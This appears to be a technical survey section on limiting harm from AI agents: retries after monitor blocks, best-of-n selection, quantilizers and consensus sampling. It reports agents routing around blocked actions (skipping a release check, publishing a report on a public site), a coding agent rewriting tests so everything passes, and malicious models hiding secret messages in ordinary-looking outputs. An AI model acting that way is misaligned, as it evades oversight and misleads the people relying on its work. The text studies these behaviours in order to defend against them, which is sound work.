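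The formula assumes that every retry starts from the same context. If the program instead tells the agent about the block, the next proposal may be better or worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident where a software release failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent's next idea was to publish the report on a public website.

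Telling an agent why its action was blocked can help. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested agents whose tool calls had to satisfy fixed rules. Without an explanation, the smallest model often repeated itself, making 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. When the system named the missing requirement, such as looking up the user first, blocked calls across all the models fell from 983 to 719. Even then, agents later carried out only 9.1% of denied actions properly, up from 5.5%.

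### Measured harm with and without retries

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured what happens when agents may continue after a block. In the main experiment, an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B carried out 7,200 runs of command-line tasks. A run counted as harmful if the agent broke a rule, for example by using the network or changing files outside its workspace. A smaller model scored each command, and two versions of a gate, one lenient and one strict, blocked commands whose scores were too high. A third gate checked actions at a simulated airline service desk, where harm meant changing a booking against the airline's policy. The table shows the share of harmful runs:

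| Gate | No blocking | A block ends the run | The agent may retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, command line | 34.5% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Strict, command line | 34.5% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Airline | 51.2% | 46.3% | 49.8% |

Compared with ending the run, allowing retries reduced the strict gate's benefit by about a quarter, the lenient gate's by more than two fifths and the airline gate's by nearly three quarters. The figures for ending the run come from recorded runs, cut off where the gate would have blocked them, while the retry figures come from new runs.

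Retries also let agents finish more tasks. With the strict gate, the agent succeeded in at least 39% of runs when allowed up to two retries, compared with the 33.4% it would have reached if a block ended the run. Per 100 runs, retrying added five or six successes and six or seven harmful runs.

Checking an agent's actions before they run achieves little if the monitor can't recognise the danger. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary desktop tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. The best monitor had classified 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test. But when it checked the agent's actions before they ran, the number of tasks completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15, which could be due to chance.

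### When a block should end the run

The developer rarely knows what share of an agent's proposals are bad in a given context, but each block provides evidence about it. Suppose 99% of contexts are ordinary, with 1% bad proposals, and the other 1% are dangerous, with 95% bad proposals. The monitor blocks 1.9% of proposals in ordinary contexts and 85.6% in dangerous ones. With the same monitor as before, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

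| Blocks in a row | Chance that the context is dangerous | Next attempt does harm | Next attempt succeeds safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 97% |
| 1 | 31% | 3.0% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 9.1% | 9.2% |

Another attempt is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. Before any block, that holds if a harmful action is less than about 500 times as bad as a successful one is good. The limit falls to about 23 times after one block and to about 1 after two, when harm and success are about equally likely. If harm is ten times as bad as success is good, the program should allow one retry and end the run at the second block, but if harm is 100 times as bad, it should end the run at the first.

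Claude Code has a more permissive rule. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is present. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in its published test, or about one in 250. At that rate, ending the run after every block would needlessly interrupt many long coding sessions.

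The same classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. If an agent proposed only such actions and the classifier judged each one independently, there would be a 43% chance that one got through before three blocks in a row ended the run. If the first block ended the run, the chance would be 17%. The classifier would probably judge similar actions alike, which would bring the two figures closer together. Allowing three attempts may be acceptable for changes that a developer can undo, but it is hard to justify for deleting the only copy of a database.

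Whether an agent can retry a blocked action also depends on why it was blocked. If the agent only forgot to look up a customer, it can correct the mistake and try again. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that tells the agent which rule it broke and applies the same fixed rules to the new call, so the retry can't pass because a monitor erred by chance. Other blocks need a person's decision. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, but it failed because of a formatting error. The agent silently tried again, and the system blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a staff member.

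## Sampling rules that limit risk by abstaining or selecting less

Any rule that draws many candidates and picks among them can select a rare harmful one, just as retrying after a block can. For a few such rules, researchers have proved limits on how much the selection can raise the probability of harm. These limits cover every kind of harm, even kinds that nobody can recognise, but they only cap the probability of harm at a multiple of the risk in the models that supply the candidates.

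### The best of n samples

When developers use best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ responses from one model and returns the highest-scoring one. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response.

The program can return a harmful response only if at least one of the $n$ draws is harmful. If a single draw is harmful with probability $p$, then

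$$P(\text{harmful result}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples can raise the risk to at most about one in 10,000. This limit is proven for any scoring method, including the worst possible one.

If harmful responses score no differently from harmless ones, the risk stays at $p$. If they always score lowest, the program returns one only when all $n$ draws are harmful, which has probability $p^n$. The risk reaches the limit when harmful responses always score highest. For example, suppose a coding agent is scored by the share of tests its program passes, one attempt in 10,000 rewrites the tests so that everything passes, and the other attempts always fail at least one test. The best of 100 attempts will then be one that rewrote the tests 1% of the time, and the best of 10,000 will be one 63% of the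 time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never returns anything the original model couldn't have produced, so finding a rare exploit depends on its original probability and the number of draws.

Researchers often measure the effect of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the returned responses have become. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual formula for it, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper limit. For $n=100$, that limit is 3.6 in natural logarithms. A low average doesn't rule out a large increase in rare harm, because the same selection can make a particular response almost 100 times as likely.

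### Selecting too hard

A score can be a good guide to most responses and still fail at the very top. Let $r(u)$ be the true value of a response whose score is higher than a share $u$ of all responses. The average true value of the best of $n$ is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Suppose that $r(u)=u$ for most responses, but the top 0.1% exploit a flaw in the score and each have a true value of −10. The average value rises from 0.49 for a single draw to 0.80 for the best of nine, then falls to 0.44 for the best of 50 and −0.06 for the best of 100. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and finds it by setting the derivative of the average value with respect to $n$ to zero. That calculation requires some knowledge of the true values, which developers often lack for rare harm.

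*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as the program chose among more answers. To counter this, the paper lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. It identifies them with a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, because that network's predictions are poor on unusual ones. With this penalty, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew.

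More samples don't always cause this problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value theory to work out when accuracy keeps rising and when it falls. Suppose, for example, that right and wrong answers are equally common and that their scores follow normal distributions. Right answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 62% of the answers that score above 1 are right, but 75% of those above 3 are wrong, as are more than 99% of those above 5. The more answers a program draws, the more likely it is to select one that scores above 5.

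In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, selection did not noticeably increase cheating. An automatic judge checked 2,300 successful attempts for edits to the tests, writes to the file that records the result, and copying from the reference solution. It found cheating in 17 of them, and no selection setting differed significantly from the baseline. The selecting model chose to install software packages more often than random choice would have, but the judge did not count ordinary internet use as cheating. Because the program chose among only a few proposals per turn and the judge checked only attempts that passed, the experiment does not show how heavier selection affects other kinds of harm.

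### Quantilizers

A program can limit the damage from a flawed score by choosing at random among several high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

The rule starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions people usually take in a situation, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and draws from that part at random. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore draws from the top 1%. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of $q$, so dividing each one's probability by $q$ makes them add up to one. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action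 $a$ does, and $Q(a)$ is its new probability, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

If the base distribution has a harm probability of 0.000001 and $q$ is 0.01, the limit is $0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001$. A million decisions would then include at most 100 harmful ones on average, compared with one under the base distribution. The average reaches 100 only if every harmful action scores in the top 1%.

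A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 candidates and picking one of the ten highest-scoring at random. If each candidate is harmful with probability $p$, the draw contains $1{,}000p$ harmful candidates on average. Each has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, so the risk is at most $100p$. Always picking the highest-scoring candidate would allow a risk of up to about $1{,}000p$.

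Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Best-of-n scores lower under the same limit because it doesn't raise the probabilities of all the top actions to that limit. The best of 100 draws scores at the 99th percentile on average, and its risk can be up to 100 times the base level. A quantilizer with $q=0.0198$ reaches the same average percentile, but its risk is at most about 50 times the base level.

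### Weaknesses of the quantilizer limit

The limit depends on how often decisions drawn from the base distribution are harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, up to one in ten of a 0.01-quantilizer's decisions could be. If more than 1% are harmful, the limit is above 100% and gives no protection. A language model's own outputs can serve as the base in ordinary situations, but they would have been useless in the context where Claude Opus 4.7 usually attempted an intrusion.

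The limit also weakens as the developer selects harder for performance. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the part that the score measures and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and costs $k$ on average under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus $k/q$. The following table assumes a score equal to the action's percentile, from 0 to 1, and $k=0.0002$:

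| $q$ | Average score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.0002 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.00 |

Lowering $q$ from 0.02 to 0.001 raises the score by less than 0.01 but allows 20 times as much hidden loss. *When to use quantilization* adds that for many scores the best choice is $q=1$, which imitates the base distribution without any selection. Selection is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions score much better than the average action.

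The guarantee can also fail when some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose that 1% of the base actions have a hidden loss of 100, another 1% have a hidden benefit of 100, and the rest have neither. The average hidden loss is zero, so the base looks safe. But if the actions with hidden losses happen to score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and loses 100. Carey proved that when hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

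Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. The agent trained to maximise that score leaned forwards and fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theoretical guarantees applied.

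Applying a quantilizer to each decision separately may not limit the harm from a series of decisions that are harmless individually. If each decision does its own separate damage, the total expected harm is still at most $1/q$ times the base level. But suppose an agent could evade a spending limit by splitting one large payment into ten small ones, each with a probability of 0.01 under the base distribution, so that the whole series has a probability of $10^{-20}$. If each small payment scores highest at its step, a program that applies a 0.01-quantilizer ten times makes all ten payments with certainty. Applying the quantilizer once to whole runs would keep the probability to at most $10^{-18}$. Best-of-n selection at every turn has the same weakness. With four proposals per turn, a harmful series of ten choices can become up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely.

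*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step tasks by assuming that the hidden cost is a sum of separate penalties. The best policy is then not much harder to compute than in ordinary optimisation, but the assumption doesn't hold for harms like payment splitting. Without this assumption, a developer would have to draw and score whole runs, each in its own copy of the environment.

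### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer needs one base distribution that the developer trusts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead starts from several models, some of which may be malicious, and doesn't require the developer to know which. It addresses harm that no inspection can reveal, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a well-hidden flaw in a long program. A model that hides a message gives that output a much higher probability than honest models would, so comparing the models' probabilities can expose a harmful output that looks innocent.

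The developer chooses $s$, the number of models out of $k$ that are probably safe, and $R$, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Have all $k$ models calculate their probability of producing $y$, and sort these from lowest to highest.
3. Return $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$. Otherwise, start another round.

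If no output has passed after $R$ rounds, the program abstains.

Take the refund request again, with three models and $s=2$. Model A has the same probabilities as before, model B is similar, and model C is malicious and always denies the request:

| Action | A | B | C | Average of two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.637 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.396 | 70% |
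| Escalate | 0.202 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.167 | 60% |
| Ask question | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.094 | 74% |
| Deny request | 0.019 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0145 | 0.343 | 4% |

Model C supplies a third of the draws, so about a third are denials. The program accepts only 4% of those denials, because the other two models were unlikely to deny the request.

The proof follows from the third step. An output's chance of appearing in a round is the average of all $k$ probabilities, and its chance of acceptance is the average of the $s$ lowest divided by that same number. The two averages cancel, so each round returns $y$ with probability

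$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

where $p_{(i)}(y)$ is the $i$-th lowest probability. For any output, the average of the $s$ lowest values can't be higher than the average over any particular group of $s$ models. That includes the $s$ models least likely to do harm. Adding up over all harmful outputs, the risk per round is at most the average risk of the safest $s$ models, and over $R$ rounds it is at most $R$ times that average.

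The chance that a round returns anything is $Z=\sum_y g(y)$, so the program abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. In the refund example, $Z$ is 0.46, and with $R=10$ the program abstains only 0.2% of the time. It denies the request 3.1% of the time, compared with 34% if it used a model chosen at random. The proven limit on the program's denial rate is 14.5%, ten times the average risk of models A and B.

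The developer's guess about $s$ matters. If two of the three models always denied the request, the safest two would have an average risk of about 51%, and ten times that is more than 100%, so the limit would be useless. Setting $s=1$ would restore a useful limit, but a single malicious model could then force the program to abstain every time by giving probability zero to everything the others propose. Consensus sampling also can't help if the same attack works on most of the models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to be more useful against backdoors, which somebody would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

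### Risk against abstention

How often the program abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. When more than half of the models are safe, $Z$ is at least the safe models' overlap divided by $s$. With three models, $s=2$ and an overlap of 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1, so the program abstains after ten rounds at most $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time.

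The next table uses $Z=0.1$ and safe models that each do harm once in a million outputs. Its last column gives a tighter limit that follows from the same proof, $(1-(1-Z)^R)/Z$ times the average risk of the safest models:

| Rounds | Chance of abstaining | Limit from $R$ alone | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 35% | 10 in a million | 6.5 in a million |
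| 20 | 12% | 20 in a million | 8.8 in a million |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50 in a million | 9.9 in a million |

The risk never exceeds $1/Z$ times that of the safest models, here ten times, no matter how long the program runs. When the overlap is large, a developer can therefore allow many rounds, so that the program almost never abstains. When the overlap is tiny, $1/Z$ is huge, and allowing more rounds produces more answers but makes the guarantee much weaker. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other rule can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk.

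A test of consensus sampling used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images, on 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from every one. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

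The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the malicious source gave no probability to any image but its own. $Z$ is then 0.5, and the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. With only 30 prompts, the results are consistent with these predictions, but the true rate of harmful images could be as high as 12%.

### Low overlap on long outputs

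Two equally safe models may almost never write the same long text, even if they differ only slightly in style. Suppose that at each of several independent points in a text, one model uses a particular phrasing 60% of the time and the other uses it 40% of the time, choosing an equally good alternative otherwise. The overlap between their output distributions is 0.8 for one choice, 0.53 for ten and 0.04 for 100. With 100 choices, a program with three models, one of them malicious, would abstain about 80% of the time after ten rounds. With 1,000 choices, the overlap is less than one in a billion, and the program would practically always abstain.

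Real models may do better than this, because their choices aren't independent. If the first half of a text uses one punctuation style, a model will probably continue with it, even if it would have chosen a different one. But in experiments, Vyas and colleagues, whose work on copyright inspired consensus sampling, found little overlap between models trained by identical methods.

Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. One is to have a small, trusted model write every output, with short hints from larger models that may be less trustworthy. Another is to restrict the method to short or tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. A developer could also multiply the chance of acceptance by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but raises the limit on risk by the same factor, which is 32 when $L=5$.

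### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published in December 2025, proposes a variant that always returns an answer. It keeps a record of every rejected output. If all $R$ rounds fail, it takes up to $s$ of the rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance. From these it returns the one with the largest sum of its $k-s$ highest probabilities. The limit on risk becomes

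$$R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho$ is the chance that this last step returns something harmful.

The factor $(1-Z)^R$ in the second term is the probability that the original method abstains, and it is close to 1 whenever overlap is low. The paper treats the second term as negligible because this factor shrinks as $R$ grows, but with $Z=0.1$, $R=10$ and $\rho=0.1$, the term is 3.5%, thousands of times the first term's limit of 10 in a million.

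The last step can even favour a malicious model. In the refund example with two rounds, the original method abstains 29% of the time and denies the request about 2% of the time. When the original would abstain, the variant chooses between the two rejected outputs. If either is a denial, the variant returns it, because model C gives it a probability of 1, which is the highest. This raises the overall chance of a denial to about 27%. With ten rounds, the variant almost never reaches this step, so the two methods perform alike.

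The paper's experiments used simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, with 8,000 repetitions. Its main measure, the safe rate, is the share of attempts that end with an answer from a safe model, so each abstention counts against the original method. Subtracting the safe and abstention rates from 100% gives the share of answers that came from unsafe models:

| Situation | Method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
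|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority | Variant | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Variant | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The variant returned far more answers from safe models than the original method did, and a larger share of its answers came from them. But it also returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. That may be a good trade-off for a writing assistant. For an agent that can delete a database, a harmful action is much worse than an abstention, so the original method would usually be the better choice. The experiments did not measure harm itself, and an answer from an unsafe model isn't always harmful.

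### Requirements for agents with many steps

Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question. Whole runs are too long for models to overlap much, so a developer would probably apply the rule to each action. Models can overlap a lot when choosing among a few tools, as in the refund example. Over 200 actions, with $R=10$ and safe models that each do harm once in a million actions, the total risk would be at most $200\times10\times0.000001$, or 0.2%. This bound holds only if the safe models stay equally safe in every context the agent reaches, including those that a malicious model's earlier actions created.

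Abstentions also accumulate. A 0.2% chance of abstaining at each step gives a 34% chance of at least one interruption in 200 steps. In the refund example, allowing 20 rounds per step instead of 10 would reduce the 34% chance to about 0.1%.

As with quantilizers, a limit on each action doesn't cover harm from several actions combined. Kalai and colleagues proved that one output can reveal at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a malicious model's secret, or about 3.5 bits for $R=10$. Over 200 actions, the limit rises to nearly 700 bits, enough for ten credit card numbers like those in the image experiment. A developer would need a separate limit for the whole run, such as a cap on total payments or on the amount of data the agent can send out.

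The method also requires each model's probability for every proposed action. This is hard to calculate when a model reasons before acting, because the action's total probability is a sum over all the lines of thought that could lead to it. The developer could estimate that sum by sampling, but the proof assumes exact values. As with voting, the program would also need to group differently worded versions of the same action.

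Finally, the theory assumes that abstaining is safe. That is reasonable for a chatbot that returns no answer, but an agent may stop after moving half of a customer's files, or after cancelling one flight but before booking the next. The developer would have to let the agent abstain only at points where stopping does no damage, or hold back its changes until the whole series of actions has passed the check.
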